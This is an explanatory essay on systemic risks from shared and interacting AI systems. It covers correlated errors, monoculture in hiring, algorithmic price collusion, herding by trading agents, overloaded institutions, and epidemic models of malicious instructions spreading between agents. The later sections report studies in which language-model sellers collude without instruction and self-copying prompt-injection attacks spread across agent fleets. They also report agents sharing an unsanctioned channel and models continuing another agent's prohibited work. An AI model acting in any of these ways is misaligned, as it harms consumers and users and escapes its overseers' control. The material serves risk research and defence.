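If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both fail 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving the error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. In tests of 15 downloadable models on false claims, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' verdicts from their internal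 activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing malfunctions and the algorithm is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

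| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

(These invented figures use the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking in the paper. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 2 times less likely from an evaluator and 2.2 times less likely from the algorithm.)

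Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, down from 44.2% when both used evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly ranks that candidate last, both firms pass her over, whereas a second evaluator might have corrected the first one's mistake. The best arrangement overall is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its evaluator, but the firm with the evaluator would want to switch to the algorithm.

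Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that produces this result, however accurate the evaluators are. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second condition is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

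The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking but fail in others. In one common model, sharing makes no difference, and in another with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as the first. The loss can also be small, about 4% in one example and 0.2% in another with three firms. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the evaluators leaves everyone better off.

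Kim and colleagues tested the idea in simulated job markets with real CVs and job descriptions. Among the markets where firms used language models, the best applicants were least likely to find a job when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. They were most likely to find one when firms used the latest models from five companies. Those models make more similar mistakes than a random selection would, which suggests that some diversity helped but accuracy mattered more.

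### The case for sharing

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics of monoculture overstate its harm, at least in hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed as many separate ones would, because a firm that loses its first choice hires someone further down the list. Discrimination may also be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

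They also point out that a shared algorithm can itself be diverse. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired the best people when they all used the average of many independent estimates, did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and did worst when they all used a single estimate. But collecting many estimates may cost too much. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that users of one algorithm may stop trying options it underrates, and so never discover that it was wrong. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a model of hiring and similarly concludes that monoculture in that setting does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

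These arguments work less well outside hiring. The number of failing clinics isn't fixed the way the number of jobs is, and Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to later work. Averaging many models also leaves a common point of failure if every clinic gets the average from the same provider.

A stronger argument for sharing a model is that one repair reaches everyone. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, users did not have to do anything. If 1,000 organisations had each built a model with the same fault, each would have had to find and fix it. In Nagaraj and Lee's theorem, a quick repair reduces M, the size of the shock. They maintain that monitoring and detection cannot remove the shared risk. This is right for irreversible actions, such as some payments, but a fast repair can prevent most of a harm that builds up over days.

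Diversity also has a drawback if the alternative models are less reliable. The shared model in the clinics fails on 1% of days, and its expected shortfall is 20% of clinics. If ten independent but weaker models each failed on 3% of days, the expected shortfall would be about 17%, and at 4% it would be 21%. The average number of failures would be three and four times as high, respectively. So if harm is proportional to the number of clinics affected, it is not worth giving up much reliability for diversity.

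If the region can cope with some failures but not with many, the weaker independent models become much safer than the shared one, even though each fails more often. Suppose the working clinics can cover for the rest when up to 30% fail. The shared model overwhelms them on one day in 100. With ten independent models that each fail on 4% of days, at least four must fail on the same day to overwhelm them, which happens on fewer than one day in 2,000.

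The same spare capacity sets a tipping threshold for market share. A model that serves at most 30% of the clinics can fail completely without overwhelming the rest, as long as the other models keep working. A regulator could also set a tolerance threshold, such as limiting the shared part of the expected shortfall to 5% of clinics. A model that fails on 1% of days could then serve at most 25% of clinics, since 25% × 0.20 = 5%.

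Both limits depend on how independent the other models are. With the correlation that Kohli measured, ten models would be worth only about 2.2 independent ones. But that figure is for errors of judgement, and two companies' models are probably less likely to receive faulty updates on the same day than to misjudge the same patient. Using different models should therefore protect the clinics better against outages and bad updates than against mistakes the models share.

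## Systems that react to one another and overload institutions

The clinics lost their assistants because the model they shared had a fault. Serious harm can also arise when every system does what its users want. Systems may react to one another in ways that no test of a single system would reveal, or they may produce more useful work than an institution can handle.

### How one person can stop a riot

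Sociologists worked out the basic mathematics of such reactions long before AI agents existed. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

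Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51. The first rioter still breaks the same window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person.

The outcome for any crowd depends on F(r), the fraction of people whose threshold is r or less. If a fraction r is rioting now, a fraction F(r) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people out of 100 end up rioting, but with a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone does.

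Trading agents could behave in the same way if each one sells once a certain share of the others has sold. A tester could measure every agent's threshold correctly and find nothing alarming in any one of them, because the danger depends on how the thresholds are spread across the population. A long calm period wouldn't be reassuring either, since a crowd one person short of a riot looks peaceful. The example with 100 people probably exaggerates how fragile the outcome is, because in a real crowd somebody would misjudge the numbers and join early, which would set off the others. The bell-curve result doesn't depend on one person, so it is a better guide to large populations.

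### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

The best field evidence comes from petrol prices. Machine-learning software for setting pump prices became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and German law requires stations to report every price change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study margins, the gap between pump and wholesale prices.

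In markets with two stations, margins were about 38% higher when both had adopted the software than when neither had, a difference of 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. When only one had adopted it, margins did not change. At stations with no competitor in their postcode, average margins did not change significantly and the highest prices fell. A tester who tried the software at a single station would have found no harm and perhaps a small benefit.

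The explanation seems to be that, after both stations had adopted the software, each was more likely to respond to the other's price cut immediately with a cut of its own. These quick responses remove the incentive to cut prices, even though they look like competition, because a station that lowers its price gains customers only until its rival follows. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that it gradually learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

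The main weakness is that Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted, because nobody published a list. They looked for sudden shifts in how a station priced, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three such measures shifted within four weeks. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, so they estimated the effect from how widely each station's brand had adopted. The final version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

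Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the increase was almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted pricing software. Their estimate of the average effect of adoption rose from 9% in the 2021 version to about 15%, so the average is less certain than the contrast between partial and full adoption. They know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any petrol brand or software firm. The data don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software, so a shared algorithm may have contributed to the increase.

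Harm of this kind grows faster than adoption. If a fraction f of stations adopted at random, both stations would have adopted in f² of the two-station markets. Doubling adoption from 30% to 60% of stations would therefore quadruple the share of affected markets, from 9% to 36%. In practice whole brands tend to adopt together, which changes these figures, but each local market still reaches its tipping threshold when the last competitor adopts.

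### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that earlier pricing programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. A language model can start setting prices from a short written instruction.

The market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows why high prices can last without any agreement. Each of the four sellers makes a profit of 0.08 per round when all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 when all charge 2.05, the price a single owner of all four would choose. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14 in that round. But if the others compete from then on, it earns 0.12 less in every later round. By the third round it is worse off overall than if it had kept its price at 2.05, so undercutting is worthwhile only for a seller that cares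 little about the future.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed some agents to maximise profit over a long period ("patient" agents) and others over a short one.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
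| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices were highest with three sellers and almost competitive with five. So the total number of pricing agents in a country is a poor measure of this risk. The number of sellers competing in each market matters more, as does whether one of them has different goals or information.

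However, using different models may not be enough. Lee ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds each, using Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models. Lee told each agent to maximise long-run profit and showed it the prices of the last 20 rounds, but did not mention coordination or let the agents communicate. Lee then measured how much of the extra profit from a monopoly the sellers captured. When all four used the same model, the share was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

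On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they contained, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others priced just below it. The others earned more than Gemini did, so a regulator who looked for the seller that had raised prices would find one that had gained relatively little. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

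These are simple markets, and Lee used the cheapest version of each model with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the ranking is weak evidence about the companies' best models. The effect of instructions is also unclear. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. But in another experiment that Lee describes, telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

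Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could run pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag those that punish every price cut. Lee's results suggest that these simulations should include the models that competitors use, because a test with four copies of one model could miss how it behaves alongside a different one.

### Trading agents under stress

In financial markets, agents can react to one another within seconds. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Liquidity is the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. In its own assessment that month, the committee, which monitors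 the stability of the British financial system, considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

Hall was warning about something that could happen. In October 2025 he had told members of Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, though he named herding as a possible one (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank said in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the evidence suggested financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI. The Bank is also simulating herding by AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

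Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much such reactions could add to harm. Suppose that each agent would cause an average harm u if it ignored the others, and that each also adds a fraction λ of the average harm the others cause. The average x then has to satisfy x = u + λx, which gives

x = u ÷ (1 − λ).

The factor 1 ÷ (1 − λ) is the social multiplier (Theorem 2.16). With λ = 0.5, the first reaction adds half the original harm, the reaction to that adds a quarter, and so on, for a total of twice the original harm. With λ = 0.9, the total is ten times the original. As λ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit.

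A common shock is multiplied in the same way. In the clinic example, the shared model kept the expected shortfall per agent from falling below 0.20, and λ = 0.5 would raise that minimum to 0.40. The example of the finance agent and the bank left out depositors who see the withdrawals and join in, but the same calculation can include them. If every pound withdrawn led others to withdraw another 50p, total withdrawals would double, and the agent would need only 12.5% of deposits, instead of 25%, to exhaust the bank's cash.

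A constant multiplier λ does not create tail risk by itself. If a very large fleet has no common shock, the individual harms average out before λ applies, so the worst periods are about as bad as the others. Nagaraj and Lee say that anyone who treats interaction alone as a systemic risk needs to explain what it amplifies.

Their Theorem 2.18 gives one answer. The agents all run on different models and share no faults, but they defer to one another more under stress. Let u be 1 and λ be 0.2 in normal periods, so that the average harm is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. In the 1% of periods when markets are under stress, λ rises to 0.8 and the average harm rises to 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The worst 5% of periods then consist of one stressed period for every four normal ones, so the expected shortfall is

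(5 + 4 × 1.25) ÷ 5 = 2.0.

The average over all periods is only about 1.29. Adding more agents doesn't bring the 2.0 closer to that average, because the agents' reactions all grow stronger at the same time. If λ were 0.8 in every period, harm would always be high, but the worst periods would be no worse than the rest. The tail risk comes from the change in λ, so a supervisor would need to measure how agents behave in a crisis as well as on an ordinary day.

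Using different models does not fix this. Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that do not become more deferential under stress, or dividing them into groups that face separate conditions, though they acknowledge that a market-wide crisis would reach every group.

Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. The closest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, which Nagaraj and Lee describe. It gave language models a task first run with finance professionals, who received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. A trader who ignores the hint and follows the others contributes to a cascade. The models followed their own hint 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'.

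So language models may herd less than people do, at least without special instructions. When given explicit guidance on maximising profit, some models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but they also followed it more often when it wasn't. A bank would probably give its agents such guidance. Nagaraj and Lee propose repeating the experiment with short deadlines or conflicting hints to see whether λ rises and by how much.

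Similar reactions could occur outside finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes herding and collusion among agents that trade electricity on a grid, but these are scenarios rather than experiments.

### Good work that arrives too fast

Institutions can also fail when AI helps people produce more valid work than staff can process. Suppose a court office can clear 100 cases a week. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, the time each one takes varies at random, and a single team handles them in order. The average time a case spends in the system, including the wait, is then

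1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) weeks.

The table converts this to working hours, with 40 hours to a week.

| Cases arriving each week | Average time in the system | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 minutes | 1 |
| 80 | 2 hours (a twentieth of a week) | 4 |
| 90 | 4 hours | 9 |
| 95 | 8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 40 hours (a full week) | 99 |
| 110 | keeps growing | 10 more every week |

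Increasing arrivals by 24%, from 80 to 99 cases a week, makes the average case take 20 times as long. Above 100 cases a week, the backlog keeps growing. At 110 a week, the backlog reaches 520 cases after a year, and if arrivals then fell to 90 a week, it would take another year to clear.

The office has both kinds of threshold. If the head of the office will accept an average of one working day per case, the tolerance threshold is 95 cases a week. The tipping threshold is 100 cases a week, regardless of how good the cases are. Testing whether an AI system drafts sound court papers would not reveal either threshold.

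Real offices don't follow the formula exactly, because they put urgent cases first and work overtime when they fall behind. Delays below capacity also depend on how irregular the work is. If cases arrived at fixed intervals and each took the same time, nobody would have to wait unless arrivals exceeded 100. But work is normally irregular, and people all using AI tools to respond to the same event would make it more irregular.

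### Software flaws and public comments

Software security is the clearest current case. AI tools now find large numbers of genuine flaws, and each report is useful because it lets someone fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. But someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech on AI's effects on the financial system, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI was uncovering many flaws. She said that patching must happen quickly across banks, their technology suppliers, and energy and telecoms networks, and called this "no small task", as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports.

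A large number of open reports would not prove that software maintainers are past their tipping threshold. Suppose AI tools have reported 5,000 flaws and a public list marks 200 as fixed. Many of the reports could be recent, some of the flaws could be minor, and some fixes could be missing from the list. The reports would also have gone to many separate teams, some of which may be coping well while others are overwhelmed.

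Delay matters most if attackers can use similar AI tools to find the same flaws, because the longer a flaw waits in the queue, the longer they can exploit it. Even if attackers exploited a steady 1% of known flaws, doubling the number of known flaws would double the number exploited.

Public consultations can be overloaded without any visible queue. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with automated software. The commission repealed the rules that December. An agency that makes one decision about all the comments can still finish on time by giving each one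 less attention, but people with something new to say are then less likely to be heard.

Those comments came before modern chatbots, and most were worthless, unlike genuine reports of software flaws. An agency can group identical comments and read one of each, but this becomes harder when a language model can word every comment differently.

### Whether institutions can keep up

As more cases arrive, institutions can hire staff, charge fees, limit how much each person submits or reject weak cases early. AI adds to the work, but it may also help them sort and handle cases. In software, for example, a model that finds a flaw might also draft the repair. Somebody still has to test the repair, so a large company can probably make more use of this than a volunteer who maintains a small program.

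More capacity doesn't guarantee shorter delays, because the wait depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. Suppose AI raises the court office's capacity from 100 to 150 cases a week, while arrivals rise from 80 to 145. The office clears more cases, but the gap shrinks from 20 to 5 and the average case takes four times as long.

How long an institution has to adapt depends largely on how fast arrivals and capacity grow. If arrivals start at 80 a week and double every year, while capacity starts at 100 and grows by 50% a year, arrivals overtake capacity after about nine months. If capacity grows faster than arrivals, arrivals never overtake it. A larger starting gap delays overload, but over several years the growth rates matter more.

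To find out whether caseloads are growing faster than an institution's capacity to handle them, an evaluator would need weekly counts of new and completed cases, and the age of those still open. For software flaws, a single total of fixed and open flaws mixes old reports with new ones, so it would be more informative to take all the flaws reported in one month, record what share had a fix after 90 days, and repeat this for later months. If that share fell as the number of reports rose, people would be finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, whereas a level share would mean maintainers were keeping pace, even with thousands of reports open.

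The evaluator would also have to check the quality of the work, since staff can clear a queue by reviewing each case less carefully. For software, this means counting repairs that fail or create new flaws. For courts and consultations, experienced staff could re-examine random samples of cases from before and after the number of cases rose, without seeing the original decisions. The evaluator could then compare how often they disagreed with those decisions in each period.

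## Failures that spread from system to system

Some AI failures spread from one system to another. For example, an assistant might read a malicious instruction in a file, store the instruction, and copy it into files that other people's assistants will read. Testing one assistant can show whether it follows the instruction, but not whether the instruction would die out after a few assistants or spread to millions. Epidemiologists have studied the same question about diseases for a century, and researchers have applied their mathematics to AI agents.

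### Why one is the threshold

The basic model of an epidemic sorts a population into three groups. Susceptible members can catch the infection, infected members can pass it on, and recovered members can do neither. An AI agent is infected if it carries a fault or a malicious instruction and can pass it on. It is recovered once someone has cleaned it and protected it against the same attack.

The reproduction number R is the average number of other systems that one infected system infects. It depends on how many contacts the infected system has each day, how likely each contact is to transmit the infection, and how many days the system stays infectious. For example, an agent that sends files to four others a day, infects 10% of them and goes unnoticed for five days has an R of 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2. Finding it after two days would lower R to 0.8.

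If R is 2, one infected agent leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth round brings about 1,000 new infections. If R is 0.5, the first round averages half an infection, the next a quarter, and so on, so the average outbreak has only two infected agents, including the one that started it. For any R below 1, the average total is 1 ÷ (1 − R), the same sum as in the social multiplier, which gives 5 agents at an R of 0.8 and 100 at 0.99. At 1 the sum has no limit, so 1 is a tipping threshold. Outbreaks below the threshold stay small however large the population is, while an outbreak above it can keep growing until it runs short of susceptible agents.

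### How much immunity is enough

Protecting everyone is unnecessary. If a share v of the population is immune, only the remaining 1 − v of contacts can catch the infection, so R falls to R × (1 − v). This is below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R.

With an R of 2, more than half of the population must be immune, and with an R of 4, more than three-quarters.

If nobody is immune at the start, the final-size equation gives the share S that a large outbreak eventually reaches. Write β for the reproduction number at the start, when everyone is still susceptible. Each infected member transmits the infection β times on average, so if a share S becomes infected, there are βS transmissions per member of the population. If these land at random, the chance that a given member receives none is e^(−βS). The members that receive none are the ones that escape, so 1 − S = e^(−βS), or

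S = 1 − e^(−βS).

Zero always solves this equation. A positive solution exists only when β is above 1.

| Reproduction number | Share a large outbreak reaches | Immune share needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |

The size of an outbreak rises steeply just above the threshold, so a small error in estimating R matters most there.

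### When the average misleads

Two populations with the same R can behave very differently. If every infected agent infects exactly two others, an outbreak always takes off. If instead nine infected agents in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 20, R is still 2, but an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out about 92% of the time. Epidemiologists call such uneven spread superspreading. Ten separate introductions would all die out about 43% of the time. Someone who had watched ten harmless incidents could easily conclude that R was below 1, and the eleventh might reach most of the population.

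R can also be much higher than the average number of contacts would imply if some agents have far more contacts than others. Suppose that 95% of agents have two contacts each and 5% have 42, which makes an average of four, and that each contact transmits with a probability of 20%. Infections travel along links, and more than half of all links lead to a well-connected agent, which then has 41 other contacts to infect. A newly infected agent therefore has 22 further contacts on average, and R is 22 × 0.2 = 4.4. Using the average of four contacts would give an R of only 0.8.

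A defender would have to protect 77% of agents, chosen at random, to stop this outbreak. Protecting only the best-connected 5% would bring R down to about 0.1. Rose's case for lowering everyone's risk a little is weaker here because a few agents cause most of the infections.

### From people to AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee apply this reasoning to a fleet of AI agents in their theorem on contagion (Theorem 2.7). Each agent has c contacts on average, and a compromised agent compromises each of its contacts with probability q, independently of the rest. The reproduction number is then

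β = c × q.

We can prove that the threshold is 1 by deciding in advance which links between agents would transmit the compromise and deleting the others. An outbreak then consists of every agent still connected to the one where it began. In a very large random network, the agents form only small clusters if they keep fewer than one link each on average, but a single giant cluster appears if they keep more than one. That cluster contains the share S of agents given by the final-size equation.

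A randomly chosen agent belongs to the giant cluster with probability S. With β = 1.2, one compromised agent therefore sets off a large outbreak 31% of the time, and that outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. The rest of the time, the failure dies out after a few agents. In simulations with 4,000 agents, the giant cluster's share of the fleet differed from the equation's prediction by half a percentage point on average.

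### An adoption threshold

The theorem makes it possible to calculate how widely people can use an agent before failures can spread. In an invented example, each of a million people exchanges files with 40 others, and a fraction a of them use a particular agent. Each agent then has 40 × a contacts that use it too. If a compromised agent compromises each contact with a probability of 10%,

β = 40 × a × 0.1 = 4a,

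which is above 1 when adoption is above 25%.

| Adoption | Reproduction number | What one compromised agent leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | about 2 compromised agents on average |
| 20% | 0.8 | 5 on average |
| 24% | 0.96 | 25 on average |
| 26% | 1.04 | an 8% chance of about 20,000 |
| 30% | 1.2 | a 31% chance of about 94,000 |
| 50% | 2 | an 80% chance of about 400,000 |

A tester who measured how often one agent compromises another would get 10% in every row. The incident record would also look reassuring for a long time, because even at 24% adoption a typical compromise stops after a few agents.

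This adoption threshold is equivalent to the immunity threshold. If everyone used the agent, R would be 4, and 75% of people would have to be immune to prevent a large outbreak. People who don't use the agent can't pass on the infection, so they count as immune, and at 25% adoption they make up the required 75%. The adoption threshold is higher for a more resistant agent. If q fell from 10% to 5%, spread would become possible only above 50% adoption. If q fell below 2.5%, there would be no large outbreak even if everyone used the agent.

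### Contacts that nobody counted

The calculation underestimates the risk if operators count too few contacts, which is easy to do. A compromise can spread through technical links, such as shared passwords and tools, or through persuasion, when one agent asks another to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee add the two routes together (Theorem 2.21). If technical links alone give an R of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and the fleet could lose 31% of its agents even though its technical links had passed inspection.

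Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent talked into a harmful act can then spread the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the larger number alone matters, and 0.8 would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the sum because it gives an earlier warning.

Some links between systems exist by accident. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines public software for testing many agents in parallel. With one program's default settings, two supposedly separate test environments shared a network, and the researchers could pass data between them. Another program gave each environment its own network, and a similar transfer failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a case outside the laboratory. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about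 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate environments had used an unsanctioned channel to share what they were doing.

### Separating agents into blocks

An operator can limit an outbreak by dividing the fleet into blocks that have no contact with one another. Nagaraj and Lee prove that with m equal blocks, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches at most S ÷ m of the fleet. With β = 2, this limit is 80% of the fleet if it is undivided, 20% with four blocks and 5% with 16. Agents within the affected block are no safer than before, because the theorem assumes that each agent keeps the same number of contacts. If the division also removes contacts, R falls too.

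The limit holds only when an outbreak has one starting point. An attacker who compromises an agent in each of four blocks out of 16 can reach 20% of the fleet, and one who gets into all 16 can reach 80%, as if the blocks did not exist. So the number of blocks matters less than whether an attacker has to break into each one separately. Blocks do not meet this condition if they share passwords or suppliers, or if they install the same faulty update, a common shock that would start an outbreak everywhere at once.

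Blocks also fail to contain an outbreak if they separate only the technical links. If agents can still message one another across the whole fleet, and persuasion alone gives an R above 1, the outbreak can spread through messages however many blocks there are. Nagaraj and Lee say that nobody currently divides agents by whom they may message.

### Measured and projected reproduction numbers

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports the most direct measurement so far. It simulated communities of 30 people, each with a personal assistant that had its own private memory. The assistants could not talk to one another, but they read and wrote files that their users exchanged. At the start, three files in each community contained a malicious instruction. The study tested each of four models in three communities, for a total of 12 runs of more than 50 time steps each.

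The researchers traced which assistant infected which. The table gives R for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, when most others were still clean. The dispersion k describes how unevenly these assistants spread the infection. A k below 1 means that most infect few or no others while a few infect many, and a very large k means that the numbers they infect differ only by chance.

| Model | Early R | Early infections counted | Dispersion k | Share of assistants reached |
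|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 19 | over 1,000 | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 30 | 1.18 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 29 | 0.62 | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 25 | 0.37 | 77–97% |
| All four | 1.66 | 103 | 0.79 | 60–100% |

Every model was above the threshold. Across all the runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions. For comparison, estimates of the dispersion parameter k for SARS and COVID-19 are roughly between 0.1 and 0.6.

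The samples are small, and one superspreader can change the result. A single Kimi assistant infected 19 others. Without it, Kimi's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.12, and the model would no longer stand out.

The measured values of R may also be too low. With three starting points among 30 assistants, the final-size equation becomes S = 1 − 0.9 × e^(−βS), which predicts that an R of 1.57 to 1.59 would lead to about 70% of assistants being infected. But the attack reached 90% to 100% of assistants with those two models. This is probably because even early spreaders in a group of 30 soon run out of others to infect, so counting their infections understates how many they would cause in a large population.

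In a separate set of smaller communities, an assistant that read an infected file adopted its instruction 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Limited exposure therefore slowed the spread more than resistance did. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so screening the most widely read files could prevent a large share of infections.

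### How recovery changes the result

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) projected a much larger R of 21 to 32. They tested a self-copying attack in 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, with five different models. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, and in 40% to 84% depending on the model. They observed chains of up to five agents and calculated what might happen across the roughly 40,000 OpenClaw agents in use.

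The projection assumes that every agent meets five others in each interaction cycle, that all agents are equally well connected, and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Cleaned agents can catch the infection again. The infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, or 95% to 97% of all agents, because at that level each infected agent infects exactly one other before operators clean it.

Most of the difference from the values in *Share-Borne AI Virus* comes from the 5% cleaning rate. If operators cleaned 50% of infected agents per cycle, the same formula would give an R of 1.6 to 2.4, and 37% to 58% of agents would stay infected. If each agent also met only one other per cycle, the infection would die out at the overall success rate. The models and the attack are the same in all these cases, so the R of 21 to 32 is best read as what would follow if almost nobody intervened, not as a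 measured property of OpenClaw.

Zhang and colleagues also tested defences. Stopping agents from running unapproved commands blocked all of the attack's harmful actions, but the agents still passed the instruction on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without this defence. Counting only harmful actions would therefore have missed the spread. Running the agents' tools in an isolated environment, where changes to their settings did not last, stopped the spread in every trial. None of the public OpenClaw configurations the researchers examined had this protection switched on.

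Warnings give weaker protection. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), ideas spread from agent to agent through ordinary messages but failed to spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. But in the OpenClaw tests, the strongest written warning only cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. At 37%, with five contacts per cycle, each infected agent would still infect almost two others in the first cycle.

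### What happens when an agent inherits unsafe work

Wu and colleagues propose that an outbreak can begin without an attacker. An agent may occasionally start breaking rules by itself, and other agents may do the same when they take over its work. Their model adds a fourth group to the usual three, for agents that have received unsafe material but not yet acted on it. The model tracks individual work sessions because resetting a session can make the same agent susceptible again.

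If all agents are alike, R is the number of handovers an unsafe session makes before someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that the recipient goes along with the unsafe behavior. With several kinds of agent, the calculation must include which kinds hand work to which. Suppose planning agents hand work only to coding agents, and coding agents only to planning agents. Each unsafe planner makes 1.6 coders unsafe on average, and each unsafe coder makes 0.9 planners unsafe. One unsafe planner therefore leads to 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 unsafe planners two steps later, so R is the square root of 1.44, or 1.2 per step. The coders look safe when considered alone, and a test in which planners handed work only to other planners would miss the problem.

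Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 tasks each to measure how readily they would continue another agent's unsafe work. On normal tasks, the models took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time. When given unsafe work that another agent had started, they continued it 40% to 95% of the time. Asking directly for the same harmful result had less effect. For example, one version of DeepSeek complied with 40% of direct requests but continued the unsafe work in 85% of cases.

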